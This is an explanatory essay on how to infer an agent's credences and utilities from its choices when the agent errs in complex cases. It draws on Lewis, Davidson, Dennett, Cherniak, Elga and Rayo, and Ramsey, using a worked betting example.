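# How to attribute beliefs and values to agents that reason well only in simple cases

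## What an interpreter has to work out, and from what evidence

To attribute beliefs and values to an agent is to infer from its behavior what it takes to be true and what it wants to happen. Philosophers and decision theorists have worked on this problem for about a century, mostly with perfect reasoners in mind. People are not perfect reasoners, and language models may not be either. They often choose sensibly in simple cases but go wrong in complicated ones, and it is unclear how much an interpreter can still say about their beliefs and values.

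Suppose Ann gets two offers on the same morning. The first is a choice between bet A, which pays £10 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise, and bet B, which pays £6 if it stays dry and nothing otherwise. She takes A. The second is a choice between contracts C and D, set out in a page of small print. Each contract lists four combinations of whether it rains tomorrow, whether her bus is on time and whether the home team wins a football match. C pays £10 if any of its combinations comes about, and D pays £6 on the same terms. Ann reads both and takes D. If she had sorted the lists, she would have found that C's combinations are exactly the four with rain and D's are exactly the four without, so C is the same bet as A and D is the same bet as B. An interpreter who sees both choices has to work out what Ann wants.

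Decision theorists describe an agent like Ann with two sets of numbers. A credence is how confident she is in a claim, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). A utility is a number for how much she values an outcome. The zero and the unit of utility are conventional, as on a thermometer. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by her credences. Suppose that Ann's credence in rain is 0.6 and that each pound is worth one unit to her:

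- Bet A: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6
- Bet B: 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 0 = 2.4

A is a much better bet for her than B. C and D pay out in the same circumstances as A and B respectively, so she gives up 3.6 units by choosing D, judged by her own beliefs and values.

An interpreter, however, has to work backwards from Ann's choices without being given the 0.6. If every pound is worth the same to Ann, her choice of A implies that her credence in rain is above 0.375, the point at which the two bets are equally good. On the same assumption, her choice of D implies that it is below 0.375. Perhaps Ann changed her mind about the weather between the two offers, likes something about D besides the money, or made a mistake. Even the first choice is ambiguous, because a person with a credence of only 0.3 in rain would also take A if £10 were worth 15 units to her and £6 were worth 6 (0.3 × 15 = 4.5, and 0.7 × 6 =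 4.2). The interpreter cannot fix the credences without assuming something about the utilities, or vice versa.

### Karl and the permitted evidence

Radical interpretation is the task of working out an agent's beliefs and desires from physical facts alone. The philosopher David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, posed the problem for Karl, an ordinary human being about whose mind the interpreter initially knows nothing. She may use every physical fact about him, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what his parts consist of, his physical history, and what causes what inside him. She may not use any fact about what he believes, wants or means. This rules out everyday descriptions of behaviour, which already include mental facts. The interpreter may record that Karl's fingers follow a certain path and exert a certain force, but not that he signs a cheque, since signing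 requires an intention. Similarly, she may record that Ann's hand moved towards one slip of paper, but not that Ann accepted a bet.

Nobody could carry this out in practice, and Lewis did not mean anyone to. He used the all-knowing interpreter to ask how the physical facts determine the mental ones. He assumed that they do, to the extent that anything does, which means that two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they believe or want.

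The interpreter gets from the one kind of fact to the other by applying a set of constraints, which Lewis drew from the common-sense understanding of persons. Two of his six constraints matter most for beliefs and desires. Under the Rationalization Principle, the interpreter should ascribe beliefs and desires that give Karl good reasons for what he does. In the language of decision theory, nothing else he could have done should have a higher expected utility. This principle alone would permit absurd results. For example, Ann's choice of A would also be rational for someone who was certain of sunshine and hated winning money.

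Lewis's second constraint, the Principle of Charity, is meant to exclude such readings. In its crude form, the interpreter ascribes her own beliefs and desires to Karl wherever the other constraints allow. Lewis preferred a version that allows for differences between their lives. Some common method of learning from evidence should lead from the interpreter's evidence to roughly her beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. A common set of basic values should likewise underlie both sets of desires. If Karl's upbringing misled him, the interpreter should ascribe to him the errors she would have made in his place.

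Lewis's other four constraints concern language, on which he disagreed with Donald Davidson, to whom he was replying. Davidson (1974), in *Belief and the Basis of Meaning*, also excluded detailed information about a speaker's beliefs and intentions from the evidence, and concluded that the interpreter must work out what the speaker's sentences mean and what the speaker believes at the same time. But he let the interpreter start from the sentences that a speaker holds true. Alex Byrne objects in *Interpretivism* that holding a sentence true is already a mental fact, and it is hard to see why it should count as evidence when beliefs do not. Lewis preferred to work out the attitudes first, from behaviour of every kind, and only then the meanings. If Ann says "I just want the money", the sound she makes is one more piece of behaviour for the interpreter to explain.

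Actual behaviour is not enough evidence, whichever order the interpreter follows. Byrne describes a walker who glimpses a motionless rabbit in the grass, gives no sign of having seen it and forgets it before the walk is over. The walker believed there was a rabbit ahead and would have told a hunter on the path, but nothing the walker did reveals that belief. Edward Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, a defence of Lewis against his commentators, makes a similar point about Karl, who is afraid of clowns but never meets one. The interpreter needs to know what the agent would do in other circumstances, and Lewis includes this among the physical facts available to the interpreter.

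Suppose Ann would still have taken A if bet B had paid £14, but would have switched to B at £16. If she values every pound equally, her credence in rain is then between about 0.58 and 0.62. From her actual choice alone, we could infer only that it was above 0.375.

### What makes an attribution correct

Suppose the interpreter has all the evidence she could use and has found the best account of Ann. Philosophers disagree about what makes that account true.

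Interpretivism is the view that to have a belief or desire is to be correctly interpretable as having it. Daniel Dennett's version, in *True Believers* (1981), is based on a method of prediction he calls the intentional strategy. The predictor treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants in light of what it believes. Dennett counts any system as a believer in the fullest sense if this strategy reliably predicts a large amount of its behaviour. He still took belief to be perfectly objective, because whether the strategy works on a system is not up to the person using it.

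Byrne restates the view in terms of an Ideal Interpreter, a human being who has the relevant evidence and never misapplies the rules of interpretation. In his version, an agent believes something if and only if such an interpreter would be disposed to attribute that belief to it. Dennett's ideal interpreter would be an onlooker who judges people as everyone does, but without making mistakes. Davidson's would be more like an anthropologist studying an unfamiliar people, working from bare records of who uttered what and when.

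Byrne thinks the view fails in both forms. He argues against the onlooker by imagining a believer who gives off rays that confuse anyone nearby, and another whose senses are so sharp that he would notice any observer, and who correctly believes that nobody is observing him. The silent rabbit-spotter is a problem for both interpreters if they have only actual behaviour to go on. Telling them what the agent would have done in other circumstances solves that problem, but Byrne sees a drawback, because no onlooker or anthropologist ever has much knowledge of this kind.

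According to functionalism, a state is a belief or a desire because of its causal role, that is, what causes it, how it combines with other states, and what behaviour it leads to. Lewis himself held this view. In Elliott's reconstruction, the everyday theory of mind specifies the roles, and the functionalist looks for physical states that come close enough to filling them in creatures of Karl's kind. Karl's beliefs and desires then depend on which of those states he is in.

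The two views differ most sharply over the reference to Karl's kind. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator. In calculators of that model, a certain hardware state counts as having a particular number stored in register 17 because of the role the state usually plays. Suppose one calculator has a manufacturing defect, so the state does not play that role in it. Lewis maintains that this calculator still has the number in register 17 whenever it is in that state. Similarly, Karl might believe he is a fool because he is in the state that plays the role of that belief in other people, even if the best interpretation of Karl alone would not include it. An interpretivist who looks only at Karl has to deny that he could have a belief which that interpretation leaves out.

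Lewis seems better read as a functionalist than as an interpretivist. Several of the philosophers Elliott criticises read him as an interpretivist, and he did write in the postscript that the best scheme of interpretation is automatically the correct one. But the scheme he had in mind covers a whole kind of creature, and he thought it should work by identifying attitudes with physical states. Elliott concludes that Lewis used the talk of interpretation as a framing device and defined attitudes by their causal roles. Byrne also denies that Lewis was an interpretivist.

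Byrne also denies that interpretivism explains what belief consists in. He takes it to be an equivalence that we could know by reasoning alone, with neither side more basic than the other. He points out that the Ideal Interpreter's judgements are themselves beliefs. Dennett made the stronger claim that there is nothing more to being a believer than being predictable in the right way. Elliott reads Davidson as giving the principles of interpretation a similar defining role. This stronger claim, unlike the equivalence, competes with functionalism.

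The dispute affects how we attribute beliefs to Ann. Suppose that the best account of everything she does and would do gives her a credence of 0.6 in rain. For an interpretivist of the stronger sort, that settles what her credence is. A functionalist can still ask whether Ann, while reading the contracts, was in the state that normally makes people bet on rain, but the state failed to have its usual effect.

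### Why mistakes matter

An interpreter who applies the Rationalization Principle to Ann with no allowance for error has to attribute beliefs and desires that make D her best choice. The interpreter might decide that Ann lost her confidence in rain within the hour, or that Ann has a taste for long contracts. If the method rules out mistakes, the interpreter will have to explain each mistake by attributing an odd belief or desire.

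The usual mathematical tools, representation theorems, are of this kind. A representation theorem proves that preferences meeting certain conditions can be described by credences and utilities. Elliott, in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, observes that the standard theorems seem to describe only agents who never decide wrongly, whose credences obey the laws of probability exactly, who have an infinitely precise opinion on every proposition they consider, and who know every truth that reasoning alone could establish. Ann fails at least the last requirement, since she did not notice that C's terms amount to rain.

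Her failure to notice also makes it harder to say where the mistake is. Ann may have understood that C was the better contract and picked the wrong one. Or she may have had a credence of 0.6 in rain and, without seeing the connection, a credence of only 0.3 that C would pay. In that case D was the better choice given her credences, with an expected payoff of 4.2 (0.7 × 6) against 3 for C (0.3 × 10), and the mistake is in her beliefs.

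Lewis and Dennett both allowed for imperfect believers. Lewis required an agent to fit the constraints only "for the most part, more or less", and in letters and later papers that Elliott collects, he described the everyday theory of mind as a theory of imperfect, near-enough rationality. Under his Principle of Charity, an interpreter can excuse Karl if his evidence was misleading. Ann can't be excused this way, because she had all the evidence she needed on the page in front of her. Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downwards as circumstances require, but he sets aside cases of irrationality and limited powers of inference as particularly difficult.

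The interpreter may say that Ann made a mistake, but has no rule yet for saying where. Counting mistakes doesn't help, because Ann made one either way, over the contracts if her credence in rain is 0.6 and over the bets if it is 0.2. The second reading implies that she got a one-line bet wrong and then chose correctly from a page of scrambled conditions. That is possible but hard to believe, because the contracts require several steps of reasoning that the bets do not. The case for trusting the simple choice therefore rests on a judgement about what Ann finds easy, and the interpreter has to be able to defend that judgement.

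The interpreter first decides how rational an agent must be to have beliefs and desires at all. She then measures the agent's credences and utilities from choices simple enough to trust. Next, she separates the agent's values from its beliefs and errors, and extends the result to harder choices, such as the one between C and D. Finally, she tests whether the values she has found persist when the wording, order or context changes in ways that should not matter.

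## Deciding how rational an agent must be to have beliefs and desires

Some mistakes must count against an attribution, or the interpreter could attribute anything to Ann. But a single mistake can't show that an agent has no beliefs, because then nobody would have any. Philosophers disagree a good deal about how rational an agent must be between these limits, and Davidson and Dennett set the standard highest.

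### Full rationality

Davidson thought that we cannot make sense of an attitude on its own. Ann's belief that it will rain explains her choice of bet A only if she also wants the money and understands what a bet is. *Minimal Rationality* (Cherniak 1981) quotes Davidson's conclusion that anyone who attributes attitudes is committed to finding "a large degree of rationality and consistency". Davidson's own example seems to require more than that, since he doubted that anything could clearly convince us that a man preferred a to b, b to c and c to a at the same time. Cherniak objects that people's preferences do sometimes run in a circle, and that this is often the best explanation of what they say and do.

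Dennett's strategy of treating an object as a rational agent leads to a similarly strict view. Suppose a man sincerely contradicts himself. We can take him at his word and attribute an irrational set of beliefs to him, or we can insist he does not mean what he is saying. Dennett thought neither position was stable, and that we could not coherently describe the man in terms of beliefs.

Stich (1985) points out in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* that if only rational systems have beliefs, no experiment could show that people reason irrationally. Inferring means forming new beliefs from old ones, so a system that "inferred" irrationally would have no beliefs and would not be inferring. Stich claims only that Dennett flirted with this argument. Dennett's practical advice is more lenient. He suggests starting from perfect rationality and revising downwards.

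The strict view does explain part of how we interpret people. If a translator reports that a speaker has asserted a blatant contradiction, we suspect the translation. W. V. Quine made this point, and Dennett took it as evidence that we presuppose rationality whenever we attribute beliefs.

Dennett also hinted at an argument from evolution. True beliefs generally help an animal to survive, so natural selection should favour rational ways of reasoning, which generally produce true beliefs. Stich replies with experiments by John Garcia's group, who fed rats food or water with a distinctive flavour and then gave them enough radiation to make them ill. The rats avoided the flavour after a single episode, and other laboratories found the same effect even when the radiation came 12 hours after the meal. If the rats believed that the food had made them ill, they were wrong. Stich suspects that the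 same habit usually misleads rats in the wild, where most illness probably has other causes, though he knew of no studies on this. Selection could still favour a habit of inference that is wrong more often than not, because avoiding a safe food does a rat little harm compared with the risk of dying from a poison it eats again.

### Evidence from reasoning experiments

Stich's main evidence against the strict view is the selection task, which Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird studied with several colleagues. Subjects saw four cards, each with one half masked. They had to name the cards they needed to unmask to test the rule that any card with a circle on the left also has a circle on the right. The correct answer is the card with a circle on the left and the card with no circle on the right, because only those two could break the rule. Of 128 university students, only five (about 4%) answered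 correctly. Most of the others chose either the two cards that showed circles or only the card with a circle on the left.

People do much better when the rule is realistic. In one experiment, 22 out of 24 subjects correctly chose which envelopes to turn over to check that every sealed envelope had a fivepenny stamp on it. This rule has the same logical form as the abstract one, "if this, then that". The two results come from different groups, so they do not show that the same person fails the abstract version and passes the realistic one. Still, it is hard to believe that the 123 students who failed the abstract version did not understand the word "if".

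The experimenters also showed some subjects what was under the masks. A subject who had asked to see only the card with a circle on the left would learn that the card with no circle on the right had a circle hidden on its left. Many agreed that this card made the rule false but still insisted that they had not needed to see it.

Stich thinks that we can easily describe these people in terms of beliefs. They understand the instructions, mistakenly believe that they need to see certain cards, and defend that belief vigorously. Other experiments raise the same problem for credences. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people personality profiles and found that if a person seemed likely to be a Republican and unlikely to be a lawyer, subjects rated "Republican lawyer" as more likely than "lawyer". This breaks the laws of probability, since every Republican lawyer is a lawyer.

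Jonathan Cohen defended human rationality by comparing reasoning with grammar. We credit fluent speakers with knowing their language even though they make slips, and he argued that we should credit people with competence in reasoning on similar grounds. Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, reject the comparison. Speakers of a language grasp its grammar about equally well, but students with no statistical training differ markedly in how well they handle everyday statistical problems, and they improve with training. Cohen's distinction between competence and performance also does little to support the strict view of attribution, because a person whose performance is faulty still has the faulty belief.

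Stich suggests that when we attribute beliefs, we presuppose that the other person is relevantly similar to ourselves. We readily attribute the mistaken belief in the selection task because we can easily imagine making the same mistake. When someone appears to assert a blatant contradiction, we look for another reading because we cannot imagine sincerely asserting one. This accounts for Quine's observation without requiring anyone to be fully rational. But the standard depends on what the interpreter can imagine, so it gives little guidance about an agent whose mistakes are unlike ours, as a language model's may be.

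### When to conclude that someone is irrational

Thagard and Nisbett ask how far evidence should be able to overturn the presumption that people are rational. They list five principles of charity, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. Do not assume in advance that people are irrational.
2. Do not favour the interpretation that they are irrational before looking at the evidence.
3. Judge people irrational only with an empirically justified account of what they are doing when they go wrong.
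4. Judge people irrational only on overwhelming evidence.
5. Never judge people irrational.

Thagard and Nisbett reject the two strongest principles because whether people reason badly is an empirical question, and an interpreter who follows those principles is likely to miss bad reasoning where it exists. They cite the Nuer of East Africa, who reportedly affirm that swamp light is spirit but deny that spirit is swamp light. If the rest of the translation works well, they argue, we should accept that the Nuer hold inconsistent beliefs rather than change the translation. One could reply that "is" might not express identity here. Thagard and Nisbett anticipate this objection to anthropological cases and add an example from European philosophy. Hegel wrote that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment. He was deliberately challenging the principle of contradiction, so a translation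 that made him consistent would misrepresent him.

One proposed principle is that we need an empirically justified account of how an agent reasons before we attribute a mistake to it. In one experiment, people thought that an unusual proportion of boys was no more likely at a hospital with 15 births a day than at one with 45. This is a mistake, because small samples vary more. We can attribute it to them with some confidence because we know roughly how untrained people reason about such cases. They use no statistical rule about sample size.

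Thagard and Nisbett concede that the case for charity is stronger for choices, since some hidden belief or desire might always justify an odd choice. Some defenders of people who bet badly in experiments have suggested that the bettors wanted amusement or self-esteem rather than money. Thagard and Nisbett accept that this could be right, but they see no obligation to take it seriously without independent evidence.

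The same goes for the suggestion that Ann likes long contracts. The interpreter could test it by offering her the contracts again with the four rainy combinations grouped under C. If Ann now takes C, she probably failed to notice earlier that C amounted to a bet on rain. If she still takes D, the interpreter should look harder for something she likes about D.

This principle governs how to interpret an agent that has beliefs. It does not specify how many mistakes an agent could make and still have beliefs.

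### Making some of the appropriate inferences

Cherniak rules out two extreme answers to the question of how rational an agent must be to have beliefs and desires. One is the assent theory, under which an agent believes exactly the statements it would affirm. Such an agent need not draw any conclusion from its beliefs or act on them, so attributing beliefs to it would help us predict only what it affirms. The other answer requires an agent to take every action that, according to its beliefs, would serve its desires. No finite creature can do this. Sometimes the right action depends on a proof that nobody has found. For example, many people have wanted to know whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, follows from the axioms of number theory. Nobody has managed to show that it does, but we do not deny that these people accept the axioms.

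Even checking one's beliefs for consistency is beyond anyone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports an example from Cherniak's later work about someone with 140 logically independent beliefs. Each belief could be true or false, which gives 2¹⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.4 × 10⁴². An ultra-fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to go through them. (The encyclopedia describes these as pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs.)

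What remains is minimal rationality. An agent with a given set of beliefs and desires must attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that seem appropriate in light of them. Cherniak derives two further conditions from this one:

- **Inference:** the agent makes some of the sound inferences from its beliefs that seem useful to it.
- **Consistency:** the agent eliminates some of the inconsistencies that arise among its beliefs.

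Suppose a man is said to believe that the dam will break if it rains, that it is raining, and that he is standing below the dam. He does not want to drown. If he could never conclude that the dam will break, those beliefs could not lead him to flee, except by chance. Someone who never made inferences of this kind would not have those beliefs. Cherniak adds that the agent must avoid enough of the inappropriate actions. Otherwise a creature that moved at random would eventually do some of the actions appropriate to any set of beliefs and desires, and would qualify as having every such set.

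Dennett had asked what could guide the choice of which inferences to require of an agent, if we don't require perfect rationality. Cherniak answers that the psychology of the particular agent should guide it. In everyday life we have a rough theory of feasible inferences, which are those a person finds easy and is therefore likely to make. Most people can get from "if it rains, the match is off" to "if the match is on, it isn't raining". Far fewer would see that if there is one guest such that everyone leaves if she sings, then if everyone sings, everyone leaves.

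What we can expect an agent to infer also depends on which beliefs it has in mind. A man who is thinking both that he is playing the trumpet and that his landlord will be angry if he plays it should conclude that the landlord will be angry, and it would be very strange if he couldn't. But if he formed the second belief months ago and hasn't thought of it since, failing to draw that conclusion is ordinary. Cherniak therefore holds an agent to a stricter standard for the beliefs it has in mind than for the rest.

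"Some" is still vague. An agent can miss any one of the relevant inferences, or several, and still have beliefs, but it cannot miss them all, and no particular number marks the boundary. Cherniak leaves open whether there is a core of obvious inferences that every believer must be able to make. He also thinks the vagueness is useful, because an interpreter has limited time too. Similarly, we can warn someone not to sit on an antique chair because it is fragile, without measuring how much weight it will bear. A harder problem is that an interpreter usually learns which inferences an agent finds easy by watching it reason, and she must already have attributed some beliefs to it to do that. This circularity does not seem vicious when the agent is a person, because she can draw on what is known about other people, but she would have less evidence to use with an unfamiliar kind of agent.

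Minimal rationality is also weaker than the standard we use to criticise people. Cherniak thinks that a person ought to make all the feasible inferences that seem useful, and only those. Ann could have sorted the lists with a pencil in a few minutes and gained 3.6 units. Unless the effort outweighed that gain, she fell short of what she ought to have done, but she is still far from the point at which we should doubt that she has beliefs. Cameron (2013), in *Aliens, Dreams and Strange Machines*, argues that interpretivists in particular should adopt a version of Cherniak's standard, since the ordinary limits and errors of human reasoning rule out the stricter ones.

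Cherniak's point about memory is another reason to rely more on the bets than on the contracts, because Ann could keep everything she needed in mind at once when she compared the bets.

### Having information for one task and not another

It might seem natural to make minimal rationality more exact by requiring agents to respect every obvious inference and excusing them from the rest. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, show that this fails if each agent has a single set of credences. If A entails B, a sensible agent should be at least as confident of B as of A, that is, q(A) ≤ q(B), where q is the agent's credence. Now take a long proof in which every step is obvious:

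q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ)

It follows that q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ), although the inference from the first line to the last may be far from obvious. An agent that respected every obvious inference would therefore also respect every inference made up of obvious steps.

They propose instead that one agent can have several sets of credences, each of which guides it in different circumstances. For example, suppose two people are trying to complete a six-letter English word that ends in MT. One fills in DREA and the other is stuck, though both know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it. The stuck solver could use the word in an essay, and would say yes if asked whether "dreamt" ends in MT. He has the information for those purposes but not for solving the puzzle.

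Elga and Rayo represent such a person with an access table. Each row gives a type of situation and the credences that guide the person in it. Every row obeys the laws of probability, but the rows may differ from one another. In a given situation, the person should maximise expected utility by the credences in that row. Ann's table might look like this:

| Situation | Credence in rain | Credence that C pays | Better contract by that row |
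|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the contracts with the lists mixed up | 0.6 | 0.3 | D (4.2 against 3) |
| Reading the contracts with the lists sorted | 0.6 | 0.6 | C (6 against 2.4) |

On this account Ann's choice of D was rational relative to what she could use at the time.

Thinking can change the table. In one of Elga and Rayo's examples, John Watson can pay £5 for a bet that returns £100 if the following is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

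((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

At first Watson thinks the sentence might well be true. If his credence is 0.3, the bet has an expected gain of £25 (0.3 × 100 − 5). But he decides to mull it over, which is itself an option with an expected utility. He sees first that "(S and not W) or S" is true exactly when S is, and then that "(S and W) or W" is true exactly when W is. The whole sentence therefore requires it to be sunny, windy and not both, which is impossible. In the model, whenever Watson attends to a few component sentences, he learns how they are logically connected and updates every row of his table. By the end every row gives the sentence a probability of zero, so the bet is a certain loss of £5 and he declines it.

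This approach is strict within each row and lenient across rows, and even the strict part may be too demanding. Elga and Rayo credit Sinan Dogramaci with an example about a card player who is thinking only about whether the next card is an ace and whether it is a heart. Her credence is 4/52 that it is an ace, 13/52 that it is a heart, and 1/52 that it is the ace of hearts. Their model requires her credence that it is an ace or a heart to be exactly 16/52, but we would often forgive a player who was slightly off. Elga and Rayo accept the point, and expect the details for real people to be too messy for a neat formula.

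Another worry is that the interpreter could add a row for every awkward choice. The table would then list what Ann does in particular situations without explaining any of it. Elga and Rayo reply that the rows should be fine enough to capture the agent's rational dispositions and coarse enough to describe them systematically. This is sensible, but it leaves much to judgement. They also mention that a fuller model could give each row its own utilities. That would make it even easier to fit the table to whatever Ann does.

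### Being in a state that normally plays the role

Lewis also required rationality, but of a kind of creature rather than of each of its members. On Elliott's account of Lewis's theory, a state counts as an intention to raise one's hand if it typically makes the hand go up in creatures of that kind. Likewise, a state is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round if round things typically cause it and it typically leads to the belief that something round is there.

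"Typically" allows two kinds of exception. A state may fail to have its usual effects in a person on one occasion, or it may hardly ever have them in a few people. Lewis discussed a person with total paralysis. The state that makes most people wince and cry out has no such effect on him, but he is in pain, because he is in the state that plays the role of pain in people generally. If we judged only by his behaviour, we would have no grounds for saying he is in pain. The same is true of beliefs, as with the number in the defective calculator's register, so an individual could malfunction quite badly and still have them.

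Lewis took the everyday theory of mind to expect people to be only approximately rational. Elliott points out that someone may therefore fall short of ideal rationality either because they are unusual or because ordinary human beings fall short of it. The 123 students who failed the selection task were presumably ordinary, and if nearly everyone gets the abstract version wrong, the people who do so are not malfunctioning.

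Elliott argues in *Of Mice and Madmen* that if "typical" in this theory means "in most cases", the theory hardly constrains what an individual believes or wants. Roughly, a statistical standard has to tolerate a few exceptions, so a scheme that fits everyone else can treat any one person as an exception and assign them almost any mental state. Elliott calls the result maximal indeterminacy, meaning that anyone could count as having any internally consistent set of beliefs and any desires, and as being in pain or in pleasure. Lewis acknowledged some underdetermination, but much less than this.

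Elliott concludes that functionalists must change how they measure the fit between states and roles, and he discusses some possible repairs. One makes new use of naturalness, the idea that some ways of classifying things are less contrived than others. Lewis had already used it to rule out contrived contents, such as a basic desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday. Functionalists could also drop the statistical reading of "typical", but they would then have to explain what makes a role the normal one.

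### Interpreting an obvious mistake

Suppose someone offers Ann a choice between £10 if it rains and £6 if it rains, and she takes the £6. Anyone can see without calculating that this is a mistake.

On the strict view, the interpreter should first doubt her own description of Ann's choice. Ann may have misread the slip, or wanted to leave the larger prize for a friend. If no such interpretation holds up, the interpreter should stop explaining the choice by beliefs and desires and treat it as a breakdown. Stich would let the interpreter attribute the mistake to Ann as soon as the interpreter could imagine making it herself, for example by grabbing the wrong slip in a hurry. Thagard and Nisbett would want evidence that this is what happened, such as slips that look alike, or Ann asking to swap when she sees what she has taken.

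Under Cherniak's standard, the interpreter can still attribute a credence of 0.6 in rain to Ann, as long as she makes enough other easy inferences. But this failure should count against her more heavily than the one over the contracts, because she had both prizes in front of her. Elga and Rayo's approach gives little excuse for it, for the same reason. She had access to everything she needed, and adding a row for this one occasion would explain nothing.

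A follower of Lewis would say that Ann preferred the £10, even though she reached for the other slip, if she was in the state that makes people in general reach for the larger prize. To establish this, the interpreter would need to know something about Ann's internal states and other people's.

An interpreter who has only Ann's choices as evidence probably does best to combine Cherniak's standard with Thagard and Nisbett's demand for evidence. The interpreter can then set aside the £6 choice without inventing a dislike of money to explain it. But she also needs independent evidence of how the mistake came about, because if she could discard any choice that did not fit, she could defend attributing any credence to Ann.

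## Measuring beliefs and values from simple choices

If every pound is worth the same to Ann, her choice of bet A shows that her credence in rain is above 0.375. To find her exact credence, an interpreter needs to observe more of her choices and to assume something about how her credences and utilities lead her to make them. Stronger assumptions let the interpreter infer more from her choices, but fewer people satisfy them.

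### Ramsey's method

In 1926 Frank Ramsey showed how to measure both the credences and the utilities of an agent who always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. He started with utilities, and to measure them without already knowing the agent's credences, he looked for an event that the agent considers exactly as likely to happen as not.

Suppose the interpreter offers Ann a choice between a bet that pays £100 if a coin lands heads and one that pays £100 if it lands tails, each paying nothing otherwise. If Ann wants the money and finds the two bets equally good, her credence in heads must be ½. If she thought one side more likely, she would prefer the bet on that side.

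The interpreter can now use the coin to compare gaps between utilities. Let u(x) be Ann's utility for outcome x. Ann will find "o₁ if heads, o₄ if tails" at least as good as "o₂ if heads, o₃ if tails" exactly when

½u(o₁) + ½u(o₄) ≥ ½u(o₂) + ½u(o₃)

or, rearranged,

u(o₁) − u(o₂) ≥ u(o₃) − u(o₄)

For example, suppose Ann finds £40 for certain as good as a toss of the coin that pays £100 if she wins and nothing if she loses. Then the step from nothing to £40 is worth as much to her as the step from £40 to £100. If we set u(£0) = 0 and u(£100) = 1, then u(£40) = 0.5. The interpreter can split each gap again in the same way, filling in the scale as finely as Ann's preferences allow.

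Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, sets out the remaining steps. Take any event E, and two outcomes b and w such that Ann prefers b to w. Then find an outcome m that Ann, if she had it for certain, would find exactly as good as a bet that pays b if E happens and w otherwise. Since she maximises expected utility,

u(m) = p(E) × u(b) + (1 − p(E)) × u(w)

where p(E) is her credence in E. Solving for p(E) gives

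p(E) = (u(m) − u(w)) / (u(b) − u(w))

Suppose Ann is indifferent between £51 for certain and £100 if it rains, and we know from the coin tosses that u(£51) = 0.6. Her credence in rain is then 0.6. An interpreter who assumed that every pound was worth the same to her would have put it at 0.51.

Ramsey's method needs a suitable m for every bet, so the agent has to distinguish very fine differences in value. Neth imagines an agent who distinguishes only two outcomes, good and bad. Nothing between them can serve as m, so the method can't measure this agent's credences, although the agent could surely still think one event more likely than another.

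A more serious problem is that people do not always maximise expected utility. Maurice Allais described a well-known example. Many people would take $1 million for certain over a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Some of them would also take a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. No utilities fit both choices. If we set u($0) = 0, the second choice implies that

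0.10 × u($5m) > 0.11 × u($1m)

Adding 0.89 × u($1m) to both sides gives

0.10 × u($5m) + 0.89 × u($1m) > u($1m)

which means that the gamble was better than the certain million.

People also make choices that are harder to defend. Michael Birnbaum and Juan Navarrete asked subjects to choose between these lotteries:

- a 5% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96
- a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96

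Most subjects chose the lottery with the $90 prize, even though the other lottery gives a better chance of winning at least $14 (95% against 90%) and of winning $96 (90% against 85%), and at least as good a chance of winning at least any other given amount. Neth thinks it implausible that people who choose like this have no credences, or that nobody could find out what their credences are.

The errors can be large even for the simplest bets. Cumulative prospect theory, a model of choice by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, replaces credences with decision weights, which Elliott describes as usually combining a person's credences with her attitude to risk. Suppose it is now a dry month and Ann's credence in rain is only 0.05. Every pound is again worth the same to her, but where her credence is p she multiplies the value of the prize by the weight

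g(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

This curve gives small chances too much weight and large chances too little. Ramsey's formula then goes wrong in both directions:

| Bet | Ann's credence that it pays | Sum she finds equally good | Credence by Ramsey's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 if it rains | 0.05 | £13 | 0.13 |
| £100 if it stays dry | 0.95 | £79 | 0.79 |

The two results should add up to 1, but they come to about 0.92, so the interpreter can tell that something is wrong. She can't correct the error by scaling the numbers up to total 1, because that would put Ann's credence in rain at 0.14, almost three times its true value.

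The table also assumes that the interpreter knows Ann's true utilities. If the interpreter had used coin tosses to measure them, she would have got them wrong too. Ann gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.42, so she would find £42 as good as a coin toss for £100 or nothing, and the interpreter would conclude that £42 was worth half as much to her as £100.

### Asking only which event is likelier

Although Ann's decision weights are the wrong size, she gives more weight to events she thinks are more likely. So if she can win the same prize by betting on either of two events, she will bet on the one she thinks is more likely. Neth bases a method on this fact, which Leonard Savage had already used to define judgements of comparative likelihood.

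The bet [b, X; w] pays b if X happens and w otherwise, where Ann prefers b to w. The symbol ≽ means "at least as good as" and ≻ means "better than". Ann judges X to be at least as likely as Y if [b, X; w] ≽ [b, Y; w]. The interpreter doesn't need to know how much Ann values either prize, only which she prefers.

Neth assumes the following about Ann's preferences:

1. *Outcome independence.* If she would rather bet on X than on Y for one pair of prizes, she would do so for every pair. Someone who would rather bet £1 on X but £2 on Y breaks this rule.
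2. *Non-degeneracy.* There are some outcomes b and w such that b ≻ w.
3. *Restricted ordering.* For any given b and w, she can compare every two bets of the form [b, X; w], and her preferences among these bets are transitive.
4. *Certain prize.* The bet is never better than getting b for certain or worse than getting w for certain: b ≽ [b, X; w] ≽ w.
5. *Alternative prize.* If Z cannot happen together with X or with Y, then [b, X; w] ≻ [b, Y; w] exactly when [b, X or Z; w] ≻ [b, Y or Z; w].
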